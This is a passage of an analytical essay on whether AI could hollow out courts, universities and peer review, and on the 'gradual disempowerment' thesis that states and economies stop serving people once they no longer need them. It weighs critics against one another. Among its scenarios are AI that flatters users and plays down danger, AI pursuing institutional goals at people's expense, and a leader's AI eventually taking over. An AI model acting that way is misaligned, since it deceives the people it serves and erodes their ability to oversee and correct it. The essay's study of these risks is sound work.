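Perhaps nobody will need to replace the experts, because AI will do their work too. Garicano's slides include a scenario in which AI works alone at an expert's level and organisations keep only a tiny group of people for the problems it can't solve. In September 2025 he thought AI was still mostly good at routine tasks. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly argues that AI helps far less with problems such as a case the courts have never seen. But AI has improved so quickly that neither judgement is a safe basis for planning a 40-year career.

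If AI takes over expert work, clients lose nothing when training ends, but the profession's other work could suffer. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once someone gives it a goal. People would still have to choose the goals, ask for reasons, challenge decisions and change practices that had become harmful. Yao argues that they learn to do this partly by doing the work they would hand over, so they could lose the ability even as results improved. For example, a doctor doesn't need to calculate every risk score, but she needs to know enough to notice an implausible one.

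Part of this conclusion follows from Yao's assumption that AI has no rightful authority to choose goals. But many people would accept that assumption, which leaves the practical questions of how many people need to understand the work and who will pay to train them. A country that now has many thousands of doctors might need only a few hundred well-trained inspectors to set standards for medical AI.

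Discipline would change more. There would be no human members to expel, so the obvious replacement is a public regulator that can fine or ban the companies that supply the AI, much as California now collects reports from Waymo. That could be an improvement, because professions have often restricted entry to protect their incomes and have been reluctant to punish colleagues. But regulators have usually recruited people who learned the job by doing it. Without junior jobs, a government would have to train its inspectors from scratch and pay for all of it, possibly by charging the AI companies they inspect.

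## Whether AI used inside courts, universities and newsrooms dissolves them

An institution can automate its own roles and stay open. A law firm that stops hiring juniors still has clients, and a university where AI writes the lectures still has students. The danger is that the institution stops doing things people relied on it for, while looking much the same from outside. Hartzog and Silbey make the most sweeping version of this argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

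### Why AI might weaken institutions by design

Hartzog and Silbey build on the idea of an affordance, a property of an object that makes some uses easy and others hard. The shape of a coffee mug, for example, makes it easy to lift and drink from. They argue that AI makes it easy to skip work that an institution needs its people to do, so it causes harm even when it works properly and nobody misuses it. In outline:

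1. A civic institution depends on expertise, on decisions that people can challenge, and on ties between its members.
2. AI, used as designed, weakens all three.
3. The institution then finds it harder to adapt, and people stop seeing it as legitimate.
4. An institution in that condition cannot survive.

They argue that relying on AI for expertise harms an institution whether the AI is right or wrong. When it is right, people stop practising their skills and managers have less reason to employ them, and when it is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the mistake. They conclude that the only way to avoid the harm is not to use it. But refusing a technology has risks too. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed their essay for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, recalls that newspaper typesetters once went on strike against computers. The strike failed to keep the computers out and helped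 to close four newspapers.

AI can also make decisions harder to challenge. A patient whose insurer uses software to reject a claim may learn only that the bill has gone up. Staff lose their chance to object too. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disobeyed orders by not telling his superiors about an early-warning system's false report of American missiles. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI in such a post has nothing at stake and no reason to defy anyone. They say the same of AI in a newsroom, where reporters sometimes have to anger powerful people. The institution then loses what Hirschman called voice, the objections of people inside it. Developers can train a model to raise an alarm, but they then decide in advance what should trigger one.

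The evidence about human ties is weaker. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who had received "workslop", AI output that makes extra work for the recipient. Of these, 54 percent saw the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42 percent as less trustworthy. This may show only that people dislike careless work, which colleagues could also produce without AI.

Step 4 has the least support. Horwitz points out that polls have shown public trust in institutions falling year after year, yet courts and universities are still operating. Courts can survive distrust partly because people have nowhere else to go. A defendant can't take a criminal charge to a rival court. Even if AI does all the damage in steps 2 and 3, the institution could become bad and still last for a long time.

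### Evidence from education

Higher education is a useful case to check because Hartzog and Silbey make four separate claims about it and cite something for each.

| Claim | Main evidence they cite |
|---|---|
| Students hand over the thinking that would have taught them something | An opinion article by two academics |
| AI produces average content, which crowds out exceptional ideas | A paper from University College London's law faculty, which also says that careful use of AI can support intellectual risks |
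| Research shifts towards questions with numerical answers | A news report on proposed cuts to American science funding |
| Students lose trust in their teachers | A news story about professors using ChatGPT |

This is weak support for the claim that AI destroys institutions. The Trump administration proposed the funding cuts, and they are not evidence of how AI changes research. The news story is evidence that some students were annoyed, but not that a university lost its legitimacy.

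Other research supports the first claim better. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. Using AI improved students' performance during practice but made it harder for them to learn, although the hints largely prevented this harm.

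The two chatbots were built on similar models, so the difference is evidence against the idea that AI inherently harms learning. In practice, learning may still suffer, because a university can provide the version that gives hints but can't easily stop a student from opening the ordinary one in another window. Although it sells AI to schools, Microsoft (2025) concluded from a review of the evidence that students should master the basics of a subject before they use AI.

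Experiments with professionals have had mixed results. Harvard's D3 Institute describes one in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés. Some worked alone, and others had an AI that they knew to be about 99, 85 or 75 percent accurate. The recruiters with the 75 percent version did better than those with the 85 percent version, because they kept checking its claims and learned its weaknesses. So a faulty AI doesn't always undermine expertise, although the trap implies that it does. But the result also suggests that people may pay less attention as AI improves.

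According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, people who read chest X-rays with an AI became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. They treated its assessment as independent evidence, although it came from the same image they were looking at. Both experiments measure how well people worked with AI at the time. The argument about expertise depends on people losing skills over years, and evidence of that would take much longer to collect.

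### Perlman's question

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. His main objection is that any claim about AI's destructive effects needs a baseline. In the abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, he asks "relative to what?" He thinks Hartzog and Silbey implicitly compare institutions that use AI with ideal ones, in which courts hold people accountable and universities pursue free inquiry, though real institutions often fall short. Perlman argues that a comparison with real institutions would make some of the risks look smaller and show benefits that the essay overlooks.

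Legal advice is his clearest example. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 tenants face eviction. Twenty have lawyers, who give sound advice 95 percent of the time, and 80 have no help. An AI gives sound advice 70 percent of the time. If only the 80 use it, the number of tenants with sound advice rises from 19 to 75. If it replaces the lawyers too, the number is 70, still far more than 19. Comparing the AI only with a lawyer overlooks the 80 tenants who would otherwise have no help.

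The tenants may gain less than these numbers indicate. AI as Normal Technology, a publication sceptical of predictions of sudden change, argues that AI won't automatically make legal outcomes cheaper, partly because the value of legal help often depends on how good the other side's help is. A tenant with a better argument gains little if the landlord's lawyer also uses AI to improve theirs.

Perlman thinks "death sentence" and utopia are both simplifications, and he does not predict that AI will be good for institutions. He recommends looking separately at each institution's failings and each use of AI. He has a stake in the question, since his law school has embraced AI, and he disclosed that Claude had helped draft his response. But the question is a good one, and the essay should have answered it.

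Perlman's objection has more force against the examples in Hartzog and Silbey's essay than against its central claim. A slow and unfair court can improve if the people inside it can see what is wrong and change it. If AI weakens that ability, a comparison of the court's work before and after it adopts AI could miss the damage for years. In Jotwell, Horwitz sees Perlman as weighing costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey treat the danger as so severe and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Their position is coherent, but it needs better evidence that the damage is irreversible. Horwitz thinks AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun as people inside institutions lost respect for their rules and roles.

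Hartzog and Silbey once held a view closer to his. Marcus reports in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that they planned the essay as a sequel to a more hopeful one. The earlier essay argued that deepfakes mostly worsen existing problems and so create an opportunity for repair. They became more pessimistic as they wrote the sequel.

Hartzog and Silbey have not softened their conclusion since Perlman replied. The abstract of the published version, last revised in June 2026, still contains the phrase "death sentence" and still gives no baseline. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the gap between the essay's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, and the case for AI tools made for particular institutions. If such tools can avoid the damage, the argument applies only to general-purpose chatbots and careless adoption, and step 2 is too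 broad.

### Text without the work behind it

In June 2026 Perlman shared a law review article. Claude Fable 5 had written most of it in less than an hour, from a prompt asking for a "groundbreaking and persuasive theory". TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reproduces part of the prompt. A few years earlier, a reader could have assumed that anyone who produced such an article had spent months thinking about the subject.

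Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, use the term "decoupling" for this separation of a text from the work behind it. They compare it to Bob Dylan's use of a machine to sign $599 "hand-signed" copies of a book. The signatures looked right, but buyers had paid for Dylan to sign the books himself. Writing can matter in three ways besides producing a text, and people notice the loss of each at different times.

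| What the writing does | Example | Who loses if AI does it | When they notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides evidence about the writer | An essay shows what a student knows | Teachers, employers and others who judge people by their writing | Immediately, and even when the writer did not use AI |
| Develops the writer | Working out the argument teaches the student | The writer, and later anyone who needs the writer's skill | Slowly |
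| Gives the text its meaning or status | An apology counts because the person made it | The recipient, or a person who has lost a part in a decision | Often only after learning how someone produced the text |

Before AI, teachers could set the same essay without agreeing on whether it was for learning or assessment. AI forces them to choose, because a remedy that restores one may do nothing for the other. An oral exam shows what students know but gives them no practice in building a written argument. A chatbot that asks probing questions may help them learn, but it doesn't show what they can do alone. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this separation of the essay's purposes "second-order decoupling".

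They predict that institutions will mostly repair the first kind of loss in the table, because teachers and employers feel it at once and have the power to respond. Colleges are already turning to oral exams, employers are paying less attention to cover letters, and at least one newsroom accepts story pitches only by phone.

An institution may also decide that it only ever wanted the text. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this redescription, and borrow an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. Families once gathered around a hearth and shared the work of keeping it lit. After central heating arrived, the hearth looked like an inefficient way to warm a house. If a university or hospital redescribed its work this way, it would stop counting a side function as part of that work, so nobody would think to replace it.

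### Medical notes and peer review

Hospitals are adopting AI scribes to write up doctors' notes, on the promise of more efficient record-keeping. This is a clear gain if the record is the note's only purpose, but medical educators have argued that writing the note makes a trainee pull together scattered information and commit to an assessment.

The argument is plausible for trainees and weaker for a doctor who has written thousands of notes. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour offer no measurements of either group. Perlman's question applies here too, because doctors often copied text from old notes before AI scribes existed, and that can't have taught them much. Hospitals could test the claim by giving scribes to some trainees a year before others and comparing how well both groups diagnose patients without help. If the claim proves correct, trainees could write their own assessment before seeing the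 AI's version, though the scribe would then save less time.

An AI scribe does not put a hospital at risk of closing. At worst, it would make the next generation of doctors less skilled, as might happen to lawyers if firms had no routine work to give their juniors.

Peer review is more vulnerable. Researchers check one another's papers before a journal publishes them, usually without pay. The journal gets the verdict it needs, and explaining that verdict makes the reviewer think carefully. Scholars who develop good judgement can then train others. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that reviewers increasingly use AI to evaluate papers that AI may have written. A journal that can't tell how much of a paper is the author's own work may give up and judge only whether the result is new. Its doubt about whether the work occurred, which Gur-Arieh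 and Fazelpour express as "we can no longer tell", then becomes a belief that the work need not occur.

Using AI to review papers could benefit science if it catches errors that tired volunteers miss. But if AI writes all the reviews, researchers no longer judge one another's work, and peer review has ended even though the journals continue. Similarly, the company behind Stack Overflow outlasted the community that answered questions on its site.

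Mathematicians have begun to discuss these choices openly, because AI can now do work that they used to build careers on. The debate intensified after the announcement of an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions. In September 2026 more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement describing solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The mathematician Daniel Litt has proposed awarding PhDs for expertise that students can demonstrate and defend, even if AI produced the results in their theses. That would be a conversion, since the doctorate would survive but certify something different. Other fields may find this discussion harder. Medical trainees, for example, have much less influence over a hospital than Fields Medalists have over mathematics.

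### More submissions than people can read

An institution can't fully control its exposure to AI, because outsiders use it too. In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its editors. In their Schneier on Security essay, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders report similar floods at academic journals, newspapers, legislators' offices and courts. They give no counts, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is in each place. In every case, the effort of writing used to limit how much people sent in, and AI has removed that effort without reducing the work of reading.

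Suppose a magazine's editors can read 900 stories a month. In this invented example, people submit 700 stories and AI adds 2,300. A filter that catches 90 percent of the AI stories and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the human ones leaves 895, so the magazine can carry on, though it rejects 35 human stories unread. If AI improves and the filter catches only half of its stories, 1,815 remain, and the editors can read fewer than half of them.

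Clarkesworld reopened, saying it could separate human stories from AI ones well enough. Schneier and Sanders doubt anyone can keep doing this and expect magazines that want only human work to limit submissions to authors they trust. Such a magazine would still publish good stories, but it would lose the side function of giving unknown writers a chance.

Courts can't accept filings only from people they trust. Many of the AI-written filings come from people without lawyers, so some of these filings probably reflect the unmet need that Perlman describes. Others are frivolous, and a judge has to look at both kinds to tell them apart. Some courts now use AI to sort and process their cases. Outside pressure can therefore push an institution to automate its own decisions, even if its staff share Hartzog and Silbey's doubts. If waiting times grow long enough, businesses that can afford private arbitration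 may use it more, and the courts would lose some of the users best able to press for improvement.

Legislators and regulators can cope by giving letters less weight, but then people who wrote their own letters lose influence. This problem is older than current AI. In 2017 automated scripts sent millions of comments to the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, about its rules for internet providers. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that the harm depends on what comments are for. A million copies of one letter are only a nuisance if officials want arguments, but they make the count useless if officials want to know how many people cared enough to write. Schneier on Security distinguishes between a citizen who uses AI to describe her own experience, help that rich people could always hire, and a lobbyist who uses it to write letters from citizens who don't exist.

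### Roles that need a person

None of these cases yet shows a court, university or newsroom dissolving because it used AI. The experiment in Turkey is good evidence that some uses of AI make teaching worse. Oral exams and the proposed changes to the PhD are closer to conversion, and Clarkesworld adapted without changing its purpose. The floods are almost the opposite of how the bus line would dissolve, because more people are trying to use these institutions than they can serve.

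An institution that automates one of its own roles could still dissolve if its rules depend on a person filling that role. A hospital can automate its note-writing and remain a hospital, but peer review requires peers and a jury requires citizens, however accurate a machine's verdict might be. Replacing these people with AI would end the institution, even if an organisation with the same name kept producing the same documents.

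Lawyers have already had to decide how much of a role a machine can take over. In 2011 President Obama, who was abroad, had a machine sign a bill into law. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that a president may delegate the signature but not the decision. A court could adopt the same rule and let judges have AI draft the reasons after they have read the evidence and decided the case. The rule would be hard to enforce, because the judgment would look the same if the judge had merely approved whatever the AI recommended. Even judges who followed the rule could make worse decisions, because drafting the reasons themselves makes some judges reconsider.

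## When the economy and the state stop needing people

The law requires citizens for a jury trial, but governments and companies also depend on people in ways that no law requires. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decisions, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that economies and states serve people largely because of this dependence. AI could end this dependence even if no person or machine plots to take control.

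### The six claims

The argument runs:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, these systems will serve people less well.
4. AI may also pursue the systems' existing goals more ruthlessly than people do, including goals that harm people.
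5. When one system stops serving people, it can push the others in the same direction.
6. People could therefore lose their influence for good, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

The first claim is modest. The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in its profile of the problem, also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived even though governments start wars and companies pollute. Someone who thinks these systems serve people badly can still accept the rest of the argument, which is that the systems will get worse.

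People can lose influence to AI even if it deceives no one. In 80,000 Hours' scenario, a financial firm makes money because its AI trades better than people do, and its competitors copy it. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. Early adopters succeed by all the usual measures. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write in *Position* (2025), the machine learning conference version of their paper, that the loss of influence may be "effectively irreversible" by the time anyone wants to reverse course.

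### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve people because it needs their work, money or consent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that schools cost a government $10 billion a year and raise their pupils' future earnings by $40 billion. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets $12 billion back, so it gains from educating people even if it cares nothing for them. If AI does most jobs and the same schooling raises earnings by only $4 billion, the government gets back $1.2 billion and loses $8.8 billion. It may keep the schools open because voters want them, but voters now have to insist on schooling that the government used to have its own reasons to fund.

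People's means of controlling companies and governments often work only because those institutions need people. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers have money that the company wants. An adult can vote whatever she earns, but her vote matters only if somebody counts it and the government obeys the result. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because the police, the army and the civil service would not help it to stay.

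### Workers, soldiers and officials

Workers can put pressure on a government that ignores them by striking, emigrating or hiding their income, all of which reduce its tax revenue. When most of that revenue comes from a few AI companies, the government has to bargain with those companies instead. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, predicts that such governments will lose their incentive to look after citizens, as some oil states have. It recommends that legislators pass the tax before that happens. But the tax would itself make the government less dependent on workers, so passing it early helps only if later governments can't easily change how they spend the money.

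A ruler who might order soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they would refuse, because many of them have friends and relatives among the people they would be shooting at. If autonomous weapons replace soldiers, citizens lose this informal veto over violence against them. A few commanders and engineers could still refuse, but a ruler can choose, reward and watch a few people much more closely than an army.

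Officials can delay an order, leak it or refuse to carry it out. Suppose a secret and illegal plan needs the help of 1,000 officials, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Real officials influence one another's decisions, so large plans stay secret more often than this calculation suggests, but replacing officials with software still makes such plans easier to hide.

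Officials also use discretion in ordinary cases, for example when a benefits clerk accepts a late form from someone who has been in hospital. Software could be more generous than the clerk, but the way governments adopt it may leave less room for exceptions. Waymo began its driverless taxi service in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are easier for software to handle because they are new, follow a grid and are usually dry. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that most ways of making AI reliable will similarly involve rebuilding human work to suit the machine. In a government office, this could mean replacing open questions with boxes to tick, so a claimant whose situation fits no box would have nobody to explain it to.

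AI could also draft and interpret laws. Elected politicians would still vote on each law, but they might have to ask an AI what the law meant, and so might any citizen who wanted to challenge it.

These checks do harm as well as good. Soldiers who can refuse to shoot protesters can also overthrow an elected government, and an official with discretion can take bribes or turn away people he dislikes. Automation could reduce both problems. The argument holds only if the checks do more good than harm, which is plausible for most democracies but harder to assume for a country whose army stages a coup every decade.

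### Why the economy, culture and the state might not correct one another

If AI weakened people's position in the economy, they could try to use the state to restore it, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons to doubt that this would work. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of their growing wealth influencing politicians and public opinion. With redistribution, the state also has to provide by deliberate policy what employers used to provide because they needed workers.

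A family becomes more dependent on the state as the state comes to need it less. If the government halves its payments, a family that earns $40,000 and gets $10,000 from the government loses a tenth of its income, while a family that gets the whole $50,000 from the government loses half.

Culture may not correct the economy or the state either. In the past, a belief that left its followers too ill or idle to work tended to die out, because the group could no longer support itself. If machines support the group, the belief can last. AI could also produce much of what people read and watch. Governments could use it to influence citizens, who would then find it harder to organise.

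Tom Davidson, who has written about how a small group could use AI to seize power, asked why the three systems wouldn't instead keep one another in good order, since the argument assumes they start that way. Voters who still have incomes and influence could elect governments that protect both. Bay Area voters did something similar on a small scale when they approved the transit taxes. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the systems could just as easily make one another worse, especially if people came to believe that handing power to AI quickly was good.

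The paper's main reason to expect decline is competition. A company or country that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will fall behind rivals that don't, so competition pushes all three systems in the same direction. That is a good reason to expect pressure, but governments often restrain competition, for example by banning child labour. The fifth claim is more convincing as an account of how a loss of influence would spread than as proof that one will begin.

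### The comparison with transit

A passenger who leaves the bus for a driverless taxi gets a more convenient ride, perhaps for little more than the bus fare, but a worker whose employer replaces her with AI gets no such alternative. Although she may benefit from cheaper goods, she can no longer threaten to stop work, and a government that doesn't need her taxes has less reason to listen to her.

The departing passenger is more like the employer, who also makes a sensible choice and benefits at once. The worker is more like the passenger who can't use a taxi and finds the bus coming less often. Seen this way, the comparison is a good one, because employers never meant to give workers influence over the government, just as commuters never meant to pay for a blind passenger's bus. Both benefits are side functions that can end when the people paying for them find something cheaper.

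Unlike a transit agency, which has to announce cuts when it loses passengers, a state that replaces its workers and officials may seem to be flourishing, so people may not realise that there is anything to save. Passengers can also leave a bad bus service, while most citizens can't easily leave their country. They have to rely on what Hirschman called voice, which they will lose if the argument is right.

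A bus service is also easier to rescue than a government, because people outside the service can rescue it. People who never took BART could vote to fund it, and a city that closes a bus route by mistake can reopen it a year later. But if the government stops responding to votes, citizens can't vote for a higher authority to fix it.

Transit also provides no direct evidence for the third claim, that a system serves people less well when it stops needing them. Agencies can count passengers, but nobody has a comparable measure of bargaining power. If anything, the Bay Area vote is slight evidence against the claim, because many of the people it was meant to help do little paid work.

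### Whether votes and property would be enough

Retired people are an even clearer example. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. They also vote in large numbers, so explicit control can protect people whose labour the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live in states that still need most other citizens, and those citizens have parents and expect to retire themselves. Their example can't establish what would happen in a state that needed almost nobody.

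In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the thesis, Davidson (2025) argues that property would also protect people, or at least those who own some. He accepts that people's wages would disappear. But if AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the income from their work goes to their owners. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners and officials, and thinks it much less likely that everyone will lose it.

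Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that owning something in name doesn't mean controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the monarch, who once had a large say in what such bodies collected and how to spend it, now has almost none. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown. On that reading, the history resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual one.

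Davidson also asked why property would depend on the state any more than it does now. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, and it matters most for people who own nothing. If wages disappear, an adult without property has only what the government or property owners choose to give her.

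Davidson suggests, among other things, that the state tax AI and give everyone a sum to invest, letting them spend only the returns, so that it wouldn't have to redistribute money every year. That would make people less dependent on each year's budget, though the state would still have to protect the investments of people it didn't need. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes that AI systems run companies that people own. It responds to the objection that this would speed up disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation have to go somewhere. It leaves some other kinds of disempowerment to political safeguards, so it also relies on a state that still responds to people.

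The two sides disagree more about leaders than about ordinary citizens. Davidson accepts that a state may neglect citizens whose work has no value. But he doesn't see how the heads of a few governments and AI companies would also lose power, since there are few enough of them to negotiate and truthful AI could warn them. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then takes over. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

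For most people, losing influence to a few hundred leaders would be nearly as bad as losing it to machines. But they could do more about it if leaders held the power, since leaders grow old, quarrel with one another and can be put on trial.

### AI that works for its users

The fourth claim is that AI will pursue an institution's goals at people's expense. Davidson thinks aligned AI, which does what people want, could have the opposite effect. Every citizen could have an assistant that reads new laws, warns her if one would hurt her and represents her political interests. He would also welcome AI taking over many decisions, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

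Kulveit replied by asking whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become something close to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't protect its citizens, since that is one of the state's official purposes.

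Another possibility, besides Kulveit's two cases, is that courts, legislatures and opposition parties could each have AI that works for them, much as they have their own lawyers now. That would preserve some checks on power, provided each body really controlled its own AI and the president couldn't switch it off.

Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, complains that people often avoid the problem of gradual disempowerment by leaving it to future AI. Davidson comes close to this when he suggests that millions of AI researchers could work on alignment while disempowerment unfolds. They might well make progress, but better alignment makes an AI more reliable for whoever controls it and doesn't settle who should control it.

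Davidson also tried to make the best case for the thesis and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and those who want the truth become a shrinking minority. The AI spends more and more of the economy's resources on things people have no reason to value, although it isn't trying to seize power.

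He still guesses, in notes he described as very rough, that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But a risk can be ten times smaller than another and still be worth preventing, as one of Kulveit's co-authors in effect pointed out.

### Slow institutions and organised resistance

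Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how quickly AI has an effect. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

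Slow change would give people time to respond. Davidson makes the same point, arguing that society will understand the problem much better once it has begun, so most of the work on it can wait. But the third claim doesn't depend on speed. A government that replaces its officials over 40 years ends up needing them as little as one that replaces them in five. The people AI would replace are also part of what slows change, since some officials insist on proper procedure and unions object to job cuts. Institutions could therefore change faster as automation proceeds.

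Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they criticise people who treat existing organisations as fixed. Wanting reform is compatible with taking disempowerment seriously. A court could use AI to clear its backlog while keeping judges who can rule against the government, or it could use AI to replace those judges.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, offers a stronger objection. He argues that the scenario includes plenty of feedback that makes the loss worse but none that slows it down, and that it treats people as onlookers. He expects those who lose jobs or autonomy to organise, and thinks today's displaced professionals may be better at it than earlier workers were. He cites American screenwriters' 2023 action to demand rules on AI. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China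 to take different paths because their institutions differ.

Jedlička is right that the paper underestimates politics, but his examples show why timing matters. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, often had only a short-lived effect, as he acknowledges. People can resist most effectively while others still need their work. He notes that Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution later.

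People may notice in time. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* had brought the thesis to a general audience by October 2026, when most adults still had jobs, paid taxes and could vote.

Differences between countries weaken the sixth claim most, because it requires the loss to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Dependence on AI doesn't by itself prove either condition. A country that kept human soldiers and officials could serve as a model for restoring them elsewhere, unless automated rivals had conquered it or left it too poor to matter. So the sixth claim needs much more evidence than the third.

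### How much work AI would have to take over

The argument may not require AI that can do nearly every job. People who are still needed for a few essential tasks keep some bargaining power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a graph in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A simple example with invented figures shows how this could happen.

Suppose a product takes 100 tasks to make. Each task takes a person one hour, and once AI can do it, a machine also takes one hour. There are 1,000 workers and 9,000 machines, and each product sells for $2,000. The income goes to whichever is scarce, workers or machines.

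| Tasks AI can do | Products made per hour | Hourly wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $20 | 100% |
| 50 | 20 | $40 | 100% |
| 80 | 50 | $100 | 100% |
| 89 | 91 | $182 | 100% |
| 91 | 100 | $20 | 10% |

Until AI can do 90 of the tasks, there aren't enough workers to keep all the machines busy, so firms bid up wages. After that, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. The extra workers have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. Because wages had been rising until then, workers would have had little warning.

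The collapse isn't inevitable. With 20,000 machines instead of 9,000, workers would again be scarce when AI could do 91 tasks, and they would earn $222 an hour. People could in principle stay valuable until AI took over the last task. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work, which is a reason to think some tasks will remain for a while. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. An official's use of discretion is also open-ended, but a government might replace the official anyway, because claimants can't go to another provider.

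People could also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If AI changes what those teams value, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values even if people still hold every job.

Different checks on a government depend on different jobs. A government that has automated its army no longer needs soldiers' consent, even if hospitals, farms and building sites still employ millions of people. Those workers could still strike, but they could no longer count on soldiers refusing to break the strike.

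## Evidence from oil states and mass armies

Some governments have stopped needing their people's taxes, and others have stopped needing most of their people as soldiers. These cases partly test the claim that a state serves people less well when it needs them less, though no government has yet managed without people altogether. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that states living mainly on taxes from AI profits will have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Oil has given some governments a similar kind of income for half a century.

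### Living on oil money

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from working. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi 1987) described a rentier state as one where rent dominates the economy, comes mostly from abroad, takes only a few people to produce and goes mainly to the government. The Arab oil states fitted this description closely, as oil provided more than 90 percent of their government revenue but employed no more than 3 percent of their workers. Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi's co-editor on a book about the subject, contrasted such "allocation" states, which mainly hand out money from abroad, with "production" states, which have to tax their own economies and so need them to grow.

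Beblawi thought that people who paid virtually no taxes would demand less say in government. The oil states still provided free or very low-cost schools and health care, and they gave a job to most citizens who wanted one. Beblawi remarks that many civil servants thought their main duty was to be in the office during working hours. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler began sharing oil money with leading families by buying their land at prices largely unrelated to its market value.

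People can therefore lack influence over a government and still receive a lot from it. However, the benefits were favours that a ruler could in principle withdraw, and they went mainly to citizens. Foreigners often needed a local sponsor to practise a trade, and the sponsor took a share of their earnings. Rulers also had good reasons to keep citizens content, because they still needed soldiers and officials and had to worry about revolt. A government that had automated its army and ministries would have fewer such reasons, so the generosity of oil states is weak evidence of how it would behave.

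### Whether oil keeps dictatorships in power

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the link between oil and democracy on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. In simplified form, his equation is

democracy = a × earlier democracy + b × oil + controls + year effect + error.

Ross measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 10 and oil by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. The controls include income, mineral exports and religion. Ross used figures for oil and the controls from five years before each democracy score, which makes it less likely that the results reflect the form of government affecting oil exports rather than the reverse.

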